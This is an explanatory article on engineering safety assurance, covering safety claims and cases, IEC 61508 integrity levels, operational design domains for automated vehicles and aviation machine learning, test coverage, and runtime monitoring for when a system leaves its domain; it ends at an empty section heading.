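# Operational design domains, failure analysis and independent verification in the safety assurance of AI systems

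## What a safety claim means in engineering

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that uses argument and evidence to show that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Its methods come from industries where a failure can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and railways, and AI developers and governments have begun to borrow them. Engineers in these industries rarely call a system safe without qualification. Their full claim is that, in domain D, the identified hazards occur no more often than rate r, and that a party other than the builder has checked the evidence.

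The domain D describes the operating conditions. For automated vehicles, engineers call it the operational design domain (ODD), for example "motorways, in daylight, without snow". A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and the claim covers only the hazards that somebody has found and written down. The rate r is the maximum rate at which those hazards may occur, for instance once in a billion hours of flight. The outside check reduces the risk of bias, since the builder naturally wants the system to pass.

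A product can be called safe only in relation to the domain in which it operates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the harm a system can do lies in its surroundings, so its hazards cannot be identified without specifying an environment. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. It approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby's later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), argues that attention in AI has moved in the wrong direction, from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

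### From hazard to evidence

Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, uses the design of a car to illustrate the order of work. (IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems.) The engineers first list the ways in which the car can go dangerously wrong. The list includes a wheel coming off at high speed, but not an engine cutting out on starting, which is only a nuisance. They then turn each danger into a constraint, such as that the wheels must hold or the driver must get a warning in good time. Before detailed design starts, they assign the constraint to the parts it concerns, in this case the wheels, hubs and axles but not the fuel tank or the sunroof.

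To decide which dangers deserve the most effort, the engineers also estimate a risk for each, meaning the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, writes this as Riskᵢ = Fᵢ × Cᵢ, where i numbers the hazardous events, Fᵢ is the frequency of event i, and Cᵢ lists its possible consequences. Ladkin points out that the standard's verbal definition, which combines the probability of harm with "the severity of that harm", fails for a cyclist, who is certain to get an occasional scratch and has a small chance of dying under a car. Combining the certainty of harm with the severity of a scratch leaves out the fatal collision, while combining it with the severity of death makes cycling seem certain to be fatal. Estimating risk separately for each event i avoids both errors.

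Calculation cannot determine how much risk to accept. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and what counts as acceptable depends on society's current values. Ladkin noted that more than 5,000 people a year died on German roads and that people went on driving. Read literally, the definition therefore makes German roads safe, and other countries' roads too. The acceptable limit r is thus partly a social choice. It also varies by technology. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths in accidents caused by human drivers.

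For a critical system such as an autopilot, Bloomfield and Rushby break the whole process into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold altitude within some range.
3. Look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as a downward pitch that nobody commanded.
4. Write safety requirements, which cap failure rates and may rule that no single fault can bring about a catastrophe.
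5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system is to work.
7. Build it, and check that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the argument that all of this is enough.

The steps form a loop because a safety measure can introduce new hazards. Engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then ask what happens when the suppression system fails.

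Bloomfield and Rushby also use the list to show which steps are difficult for AI. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, because nobody has strong knowledge of how it works in a particular instance. Steps 1 to 5 are also hard for a general-purpose model, which is offered for many tasks, because its developer does not know the environment.

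### Faults, failures and the two kinds of checking

Safety engineers distinguish between a fault and a failure. IEC's *Functional Safety* (2003), the process-industry version of the general standard, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function. A failure is the end of that ability. For example, a cracked wheel bolt is a fault, and the loss of the wheel is a failure. A note to the definition adds that when a function is to avoid a certain behaviour, that behaviour counts as a failure. This matters for AI models because many of the requirements people care about are prohibitions.

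Failures are either random or systematic. Random failures arise from physical wear or chance, and engineers can measure their rate by running many copies of a part until some break. Systematic failures arise from mistakes in design, specification or training. If a program gives a wrong answer on a particular input, every copy will give that answer each time it receives that input, until someone corrects the program.

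A failure rate is the right measure for software too, because although a given trigger always causes the failure, nobody knows when that trigger will next turn up. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the terminology "very misleading" because it suggests that probabilities apply only to random failures. The rate depends on how often triggers turn up, and therefore on where and how people use the system. The same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, so a value of r in a safety claim has no definite meaning without a D. Littlewood adds that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate from the results how reliable it would be in a different one.

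Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements are right for the intended use. (Ladkin warns that some engineers use the two words the other way round.) Aviation accidents show why the distinction matters. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies on fairly elementary methods such as code review and testing. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their main example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic system that acted on readings from a sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow. Nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and danger of a fault in a single sensor.

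An outside checker who compares the product only with the builder's own requirements would miss this type of mistake. Checkers can also have different degrees of independence. The 2003 IEC standard distinguishes an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that more critical systems require greater separation.

### Integrity levels

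Engineers need a way to pass the tolerable rate on to the people who design each safety function. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for this, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously as part of normal operation, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below are from Lundteigen, and the last column converts them into the average time until a dangerous failure in a system that never stops running.

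| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Waiting times this long make sense for a fleet, even if they look absurd for one machine. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the figure Littlewood gives for flight control, we would expect 0.09 failures over the life of the fleet, compared with 90 at 10⁻⁶ per hour.

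For functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers use a different measure, the probability of failure on demand. In Lundteigen's example, a function fails 5 times in 1,000 demands. If the demand comes once a year, the hazardous event occurs on average once in 200 years. Littlewood gives a real example, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which was required to have at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

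Engineers use levels as well as rates because, according to Lundteigen, a rate leaves out some kinds of failure, especially systematic ones, and gives designers little guidance on hardware layout, software methods or working procedures. Each level therefore also sets its own obligations, and a SIL 3 function requires stricter development than a SIL 1 function. For software, levels serve mainly to set these obligations. Developers apply more rigorous techniques at higher levels and expect fewer failures as a result. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that this expectation assumes a system's design determines what it does. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns. Careful development of the surrounding software is still worthwhile, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about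 the model's behaviour.

The standard is being revised. Voting on the general part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The third edition will replace the 2010 edition, clarify how the standard relates to AI and introduce requirements on levels of independence. Draft text from BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into technology classes. The standard applies directly to class I, but to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

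### The safety case

A safety case is the document that supports a safety claim. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, "that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". The case must show, among other things, that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements are valid, and that the people in key roles were competent. Work on it starts at the concept stage and continues while the system is in service. Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to provide separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A team might conclude with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which means it expects such conclusions to be wrong one time in twenty.

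Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. Feakins and colleagues object that these newer safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers also test their products, but they base the safety case on design decisions made throughout development, and would not argue that an aircraft is safe only because its test flights did not crash. The criticism is fair about where AI safety cases put their emphasis, though Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the AI literature also discusses development, in little detail. *A Structured Approach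 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and generative AI has none of these.

### Safety is not the same as doing what was intended

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean something close to alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf objects to this usage in a report that the security firm Trail of Bits published in March 2023 and that reached the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that, in engineering terms, alignment is a system requirement, which translates what the stakeholders want into what the system should do. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, including harm done while the system works exactly as specified.

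Khlaaf illustrates the difference between a system requirement and a safety requirement with an automated car. The system requirement is that the car shall move into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. This limit is gentle, since a car braking at that rate from 50 kilometres an hour needs about 7 seconds and almost 50 metres to stop.

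A car can meet either requirement while failing the other. One that cuts sharply in front of a lorry to make its turn has done what its designers intended but broken the safety requirement, while one that stays in its lane and misses the turn has failed at its task without endangering anybody. The phrase "at legal speed" is an assumption about the environment, so the requirement does not protect a driver coming up from behind at twice the limit.

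Khlaaf argues that a system can meet its designers' intent and still be unsafe, because good intentions do not identify hazards. Even a well-intentioned specification can have harmful effects that its writers never considered, and finding them takes a risk assessment. This answers the objection that sensible designers intend their systems to be harmless, so a system that fully meets their intent is safe by definition. The argument seems right, though it means that the difference between a wish and a safety requirement need not lie in the wording. Both can be worded "do not hit anyone", but somebody has derived the safety requirement from an analysis of what could go wrong, and it comes with a limit that others can check against.

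### Being safe and being entitled to say so

If a safety claim needs stated hazards and limits, it seems to follow that nobody can make one for a system without them. David Manheim draws this conclusion about machine-learning models in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a forum post aimed at people outside AI safety research. Verifying a system requires a standard that it could fail to meet. The maker of a metal rod, for example, rates it for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain temperature range. Testers load the rod, and it fails if it leaves the permitted range. A rod that passes for one application may fail for another. Manheim argues that language models have no comparable specification of what they must not do or where people must not use them. He concludes that checking such a model's safety is "meaningless" and that a model released without these limits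 is unsafe.

The replies under the post dispute this in several ways. One commenter imagines the same rod in the same car, with and without a safety standard in existence. The rod is equally strong in both cases, so the car is equally safe, though the commenter adds that using the rod without a standard would still be foolish. Another observes that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe to be near, although no standard exists for bears. People also don't need a specification to recognise that a system that kills most life on Earth is unsafe.

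These replies refute the post as strongly worded, because the absence of a standard does not make a rod weak or a model harmful. Another reply raises a deeper difficulty. People judge whether a standard is good enough by asking whether dangerous things could pass it, so they must have some idea of danger before the standard exists. Engineers rely on the same idea whenever they validate requirements. For example, the requirements for the 737's control system were wrong by a measure that the requirements did not include.

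Manheim responds that the bear and the catastrophe support the original point, because anyone who can say what the bear might do already has an informal but definite concept of unsafe behaviour and a way to check for it. The post criticised developers who call a model safe without having said what would count against that claim.

The disagreement over red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, is harder to settle. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to get it to do dangerous things and did not succeed. One commenter argues that this is evidence even without a standard, since the easier such behaviour was to produce, the more likely ARC was to find it. The reasoning is sound, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the tests were to detect the behaviour. To take invented numbers, suppose the testers think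 there is a one in five chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their tests would reveal it half the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or one in nine. But testers can estimate the detection probability only for a behaviour they have in mind, and if their tests could never reveal a behaviour, finding nothing leaves its estimated chance unchanged. Red-teaming therefore does give evidence without a written standard, but the evidence concerns particular dangers and does not establish that a model is safe in general.

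The two sides come close to agreement once one of the critics points out that a thing can be safe or unsafe without anyone knowing it. Manheim accepts this and offers a clumsier title, which says that if nobody can reasonably claim that a system is unsafe in some specific way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way either. The revised thesis is about whether anyone has grounds to claim safety. An untested rod may hold for a century, but its seller has no grounds for saying so. A claim can also have grounds and be wrong, as with the 737, which had passed certification before the crashes. A developer who announces that a new model is safe may also be right, but nobody else can find out until the developer names a domain, a list of hazards, a rate and a checker.

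## How an operating domain is specified and covered by tests

A safety claim holds only inside its domain, so the domain must be clear enough for two people to agree whether a given road on a given evening lies within it. Makers of automated vehicles have done most of the work on how to specify a domain. The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. The 2021 edition, as quoted by the car industry standards association ASAM, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

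An ODD describes the conditions in which the designers intended a system to operate, and actual conditions may differ. If fog comes down on a car designed for clear weather, the car has left its ODD, although nothing about the car has changed. ASAM warns that people often confuse the ODD with the real world. It also points out that each automated feature has only one ODD, so the ODD of a motorway feature that works by day and by night covers both.

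### A common vocabulary

ISO 34503, published in August 2023 as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives engineers a shared list of attributes for describing an operating domain and a format for stating them. The earlier draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts the attributes into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and bridges, including drawbridges even though they open and close. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's radio and satellite links. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

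Much of this comes from PAS 1883, a British specification that Khastgir wrote for BSI (*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, 2020). It defines everyday words with measurements. Heavy rain, for instance, can mean 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour, and night means less than 1 lux of light. A rainfall figure can still mislead, because a rain gauge averages over a minute and a radar over an area, while the rain falling on the car at a particular moment may be much heavier. Khastgir therefore requires anyone who sets a rainfall limit to state the period and area it is averaged over.

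An ODD can be more or less detailed, but a general entry includes every condition under it. Someone who writes only "rainfall: yes" has declared the vehicle fit for rain heavier than 100 millimetres an hour. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the ODD must include that limit.

The ISO format allows statements that include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another. Khastgir illustrates two layouts, a checklist and a text built from phrases such as "we allow" and "we do not allow". The checklist is easier to fill in, but it makes dependencies harder to express, such as a rule that the system may use motorways only when there is no rain.

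Now that the ISO standard exists, BSI has revised its own document, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), into a guide to using it, which explains the grammar more fully and gives more examples. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide shows how to describe wind and rain across space and time, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. ASAM's OpenODD project aims to produce a format that computers can read, so that a simulator could check automatically whether a scenario falls inside an ODD. Every attribute on the chosen list must then be either inside or outside the ODD. China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025 defines the conditions more broadly, including the states of the driver and the vehicle.

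### An ODD for a small shuttle

Khastgir's specification includes an example from a trial of the Capri project at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicles could operate in spaces shared with pedestrians, in wind of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, by day or night. The example, given as both a checklist and text, also shows how easily details get lost. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text allows both without mentioning depth. Neither version gives the vehicle's speed, although the specification makes it a required attribute.

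The table below sets out an invented ODD for a similar shuttle, with ten attributes.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Route and surface | One mapped path through a park; asphalt or paving slabs | Public roads, gravel, potholes |
| Surface condition | Dry, wet, or standing water up to 1 cm deep | Ice, snow, deeper water |
| Slope | Up to 6% | Steeper slopes |
| Rain (one-minute average at the shuttle) | Up to 10 mm/h | Heavier rain |
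| Wind (three-second gust) | Up to 15 m/s | Stronger gusts |
| Light | Daylight, or at least 5 lux at night | Darker conditions |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Thicker fog or smoke |
| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, animals | Motor vehicles |
| Own speed | Up to 20 km/h | Higher speeds |
| Satellite positioning | Continuous | Gaps of more than 1 second |

Three dependencies go with it:

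- In rain above 2.5 mm/h, the speed limit falls to 10 km/h.
- At night, the rain limit falls to 5 mm/h.
- On a wet surface, the slope limit falls to 4%.

The first dependency follows from stopping distances. Suppose the shuttle takes 1 second to react and then brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, so standing passengers do not fall. At v metres per second, it travels v × 1 + v²/(2 × 2) metres before it stops, which is 13.3 metres at 20 km/h and 4.7 metres at 10 km/h. If its sensors can detect a pedestrian 20 metres away in dry weather but only 10 metres away in rain, 20 km/h is safe in dry weather but too fast in rain. The table alone would allow 20 km/h in rain of 10 mm/h, because it permits every combination of the ranges it lists.

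### From the domain to test scenarios

An ODD defines where and when the shuttle may drive, and a test scenario adds how everyone there behaves. Under the ISO draft, engineers first analyse the ODD for relevant conditions, then combine these with behaviour from a library, and gradually make the resulting scenario more specific.

For the shuttle, the designers might begin with a one-sentence scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a kiosk in the rain. They then give each quantity a range, such as rain of 2.5 to 10 mm/h, a shuttle speed of 5 to 10 km/h and a pedestrian who appears 4 to 12 metres ahead, and choose exact values for each test run. They can find a problem before running any test, because a shuttle travelling at 10 km/h needs 4.7 metres to stop and the pedestrian could appear only 4 metres ahead. They have to slow the shuttle down near the kiosk or move the route, and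 either change alters the ODD.

ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. The kiosk scenario is inside the domain. To test the boundary, engineers could increase the rain from 9 to 11 mm/h during a journey and check that the shuttle detects the change and reaches a safe state. For a test outside the domain, an operator could try to start the shuttle on an icy path, and the shuttle should not start.

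### How quickly the combinations grow

Suppose the engineers divide each of the ten attributes into five levels. This gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, before adding any behaviour. At one minute per simulation, one computer would need about 18.6 years to run them all, and a thousand computers would need about a week. But each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations by five, so with twenty attributes the same thousand computers would need about 181,000 years.

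Because nobody can list every driving situation, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. The paper gives the classification tree method as an example of how car makers already do this systematically, but concludes that a complex ODD needs more general structures than trees.

Another common way to reduce the number of tests is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of levels from two different attributes appears together in at least one test. Ten attributes with five levels each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 in total. One test covers 45 of these, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A standard design achieves full pairwise coverage with 50 tests, compared with the 9.8 million needed to test every combination of all ten attributes.

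Pairwise coverage guarantees that if two particular levels always cause a failure when they occur together, at least one test will trigger it. There is no such guarantee for failures that need three conditions, such as rain, darkness and a steep slope. The ten attributes have 15,000 three-way combinations, and each test contains 120 of them, so 50 tests can cover at most 6,000, or 40%. The pairwise guarantee also holds only if every value within a level has the same effect. If the shuttle fails only between 4.0 and 4.2 mm/h of rain, a test at 3 mm/h will cover the level without revealing the failure.

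### Two domains in aviation

Aviation engineers have long recorded the conditions for which they design a product. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers this practice too informal for AI-based systems and not detailed enough for a learned component. It therefore asks for an operational domain (OD), which covers the whole system, and an ODD, which refines the OD for the learned component. The terms can cause confusion because ASAM and ISO use "operational domain" to mean the real world, whatever its conditions.

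For example, the ODD of a component that receives camera images needs parameters that a pilot would not list, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD's ranges may be narrower than the OD's, to keep the component within conditions where it performs well. Occasionally they may be wider, because training on a broader range can improve performance. EASA asks developers to trace the ODD's parameters back to the corresponding OD parameters, where these exist.

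The ODD also guides data collection for machine-learning components, which it does not do for conventionally written software. EASA expects developers to collect training, validation and test data in accordance with the ODD. If the ODD omits a condition, the data may omit it too, and then the component will not learn to handle it and the tests will not reveal the weakness.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works through the process for a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The system uses neural networks to compress advice that would otherwise take up too much onboard memory. One component, VCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and another, HCAS, advises them to turn.

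The operating domain for the whole system covers aircraft between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, climbing or descending at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and excludes adverse weather. For VCAS, Werner and colleagues dropped absolute altitude because only the difference in height between the two aircraft matters. They limited that difference to 10,000 feet in either direction. This fits the other limits because two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each would close a 10,000-foot gap in the 60 seconds that VCAS covers.

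They also added two columns to the usual table. One records the sensor that supplies each value, and the other records how the values are distributed, because a model's test results apply in operation only if the operational data follow the same distribution as the test data. Most of the distribution column is still empty, since developers can fill it in only after collecting the data.

An earlier ODD for the kind of system in the worked example, from the European research project MLEAP, listed only six attributes and left out the type of aircraft, so developers following it could include helicopters in their data. Werner and colleagues' version admits only aeroplanes, but it contains assumptions that no real flight will meet. It sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research, and assumes no error in satellite positioning. An aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute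 loses about 417 feet in 5 seconds, so a pilot who takes that long to react puts the system well outside the conditions its ODD specifies. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format, like the shuttle's table, can list ranges but cannot make one depend on another.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can often state the range of each parameter but find it much harder to say how the parameters depend on one another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) therefore derive the domain from operational records.

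Their method treats each recorded state xᵢ as an anchor point, for instance one particular combination of heights, speeds and time to closest approach. Any other state x receives a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to that anchor:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ determines how far the anchor's influence reaches in each dimension. Anchors with close neighbours get a wide reach and isolated ones a narrow reach. The method then combines all the scores:

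α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A state that scores 0.5 for each of two anchors and 0 for the rest has a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A state belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues hold back some of the records and decide how often the method may wrongly exclude a state like those in the records, for example 10% of the time. If they have examples of states that should be outside the domain, they shrink the reach of nearby anchors until those examples score close to zero.

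The method was tested on the two collision-avoidance components, whose true domains were already known. It used 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and each result was checked on a million sample states. More than 99% of the states that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. With the 10% setting, however, it identified only 59% of the VCAS states that belonged inside, and 46% of the HCAS states. The 10% limit applies to new data from the same source, and the recorded data included no states from large parts of the known domains. Half the sample states were also slight variations on recorded ones, so the method would presumably identify a smaller share of states spread evenly across the domain.

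The method did much better than the convex hull, a simpler alternative that uses the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the VCAS domain and checked how often each method wrongly accepted states from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% because it filled in the gap. The new method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once it had received examples from the removed region.

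These results support using the method to find gaps and dependencies that experts have missed, but not to decide where a system is safe. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method finds where data are dense, so it includes dangerous conditions that are common in the records and excludes harmless ones that never appear in them. It is also uncertain whether regulators would accept a domain derived this way. Werner and colleagues found EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may derive an ODD from collected data.

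### Measuring coverage of a large domain

EASA asks developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but leaves open how complete the coverage must be and how to demonstrate it. One of its suggestions is to divide the domain into many small boxes, with one dimension per parameter, and count the data points in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this idea into a procedure with five steps:

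1. Group related parameters, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or that pose no danger.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, with finer ones where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Check which combinations of intervals contain at least one tested scenario, and list the rest.

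Coverage is the fraction of remaining combinations that contain a test, and it is complete only when it equals 1. Engineers turn each untested combination into a new scenario, run it and measure coverage again.

Stefani and colleagues applied the procedure to a vertical collision-avoidance system with five parameters. They divided the difference in height into 100 intervals, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. The fifth parameter, the previous advice to the pilot, has 9 possible values. This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advice.

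They removed further combinations using the physics of the encounter. With the other aircraft in level flight, their own aircraft can close the vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision means a gap of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, a near collision is therefore possible only if the current gap in feet is at most

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + (3,200/60) × τ)

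The domain's limit is 1,500 feet, but with 10 seconds left, for example, only gaps of up to about 633 feet matter. Stefani and colleagues removed encounters with gaps too large to matter in the time left, as well as those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These two rules reduced the 192,000 combinations to 76,416.

They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Before they applied the two rules, the data had covered 6,455 combinations, more than two thirds of which could not lead to a near collision. The low figure is no surprise, since nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for full coverage, but it shows that even a large data set can cover only a small share of the combinations.

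Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for the step from 192,000 to 76,416, which rests on the physics of level-flying intruders, but not for the much larger reduction before it, because real aircraft climb and descend while approaching one another. Even 100% coverage of the reduced space would leave those encounters untested. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their height formula would need the combined speed of both aircraft in such cases, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

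Coverage of a combination also means only that someone tested the system there. The system may have given bad advice in that test, or good advice that it would not repeat at other points in the same interval. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

EASA wants the data to be both representative and complete, but these aims can conflict. Representative data match the proportions found in real operation, so they contain few dangerous encounters. Complete data include every relevant combination, however rare. Adding rare cases to fill gaps makes the data less representative, unless engineers keep separate sets or correct for the additions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) found no comprehensive process in the existing literature that satisfied both requirements.

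### Variation that the attributes miss

Collision avoidance is easier to cover with tests because a few numbers describe each encounter, while a camera image contains far more. A small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Most would look like noise, but a huge number would fit a description such as "pedestrian at night in moderate rain". One picture is enough to mark that combination as covered, although the pedestrian's coat, the reflections on the path and the pattern of the hedge behind can all vary without changing any named attribute. Any of these might affect what a neural network detects. EASA accepts that developers cannot codify every possible image background.

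Stefani and colleagues point out that a neural network may represent two similar inputs very differently, or two clearly different inputs as nearly the same. Tests spaced evenly across the named parameters may therefore cover the network's internal representations very unevenly. For images, EASA suggests adding a statistical check that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Such a check can detect differences that the named parameters don't capture, but developers still need suitable examples of data from inside and outside that distribution to show that it works.

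Attributes that nobody thought of cause a more basic problem. In the format that Werner and colleagues adapted from ISO 34503, any attribute missing from the list is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers have to validate that assumption. ASAM concludes that an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen list of attributes, because no list can be exhaustive. Expert reviews and searches of existing data sets can lengthen the list, but experts may all overlook the same condition, and a data set may lack it too.

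A coverage figure does not reveal such an omission. Suppose the shuttle's engineers tested all 9,765,625 combinations, but only in summer, when the trees along the path were in full leaf. If foliage also matters and has five levels, they have tested one fifth of the resulting 48,828,125 combinations. Their coverage report would still show 100%, because coverage is calculated only from the conditions on the list.

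## Detecting and handling departure from the domain

Writing down the limits of an ODD does not keep a vehicle inside them. Someone or something must notice when conditions pass a limit, and then act. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that in complex environments it is hard to know when a system has left its ODD. Engineers usually give the job to a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system in use. The process has four steps:

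1. Measure the conditions that the ODD names.
2. Compare them with the limits.
3. Warn the driver or operator, or restrict the system, for instance by lowering its speed.
4. If that is not enough, hand control to a person or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, low-risk state such as being parked off the road.

The last step depends on the vehicle's SAE level of automation. At Level 2, the driver supervises constantly and must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 vehicle has to reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

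### Conditions that a sensor can measure

Speed, location and rainfall are fairly easy to monitor because sensor readings can be compared with limits in the ODD, but the details of the measurement matter. The park shuttle from the earlier example must slow from 20 to 10 km/h once the one-minute average of rain passes 2.5 mm/h, and stop once it passes 10 mm/h. If a downpour of 15 mm/h begins suddenly, the one-minute average after t seconds is 15 × t/60, so it reaches 2.5 mm/h after 10 seconds and 10 mm/h after 40 seconds. Ignoring braking time, the shuttle travels 56 metres at the higher speed and 83 metres at the lower one before the monitor stops it.

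By the wording of its ODD, the shuttle was inside its domain for the whole 40 seconds, although the rain was 50% heavier than the limit. A ten-second average would have exceeded the limit in under 7 seconds, but using it would also stop the shuttle for short bursts of rain that the one-minute rule allows.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, accept that simple sensor checks work for physical components, which engineers design for a known range of temperature or humidity. They argue that these checks are inadequate for machine learning, because people describe a domain in terms of roads and weather while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. They give the example of an image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Checking the weather or the location would not have revealed the mistake. Fog and rain will also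 not necessarily cause a network the same difficulty they cause people.

Ryan and McDermid therefore propose probing a trained network to find where it actually works and building monitors for the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is. The street art example is a good reason to add another kind of monitor, but a weaker reason to spend less effort on the human-written ODD, because drivers and road authorities can only act on conditions they can name.

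### Inputs unlike the training data

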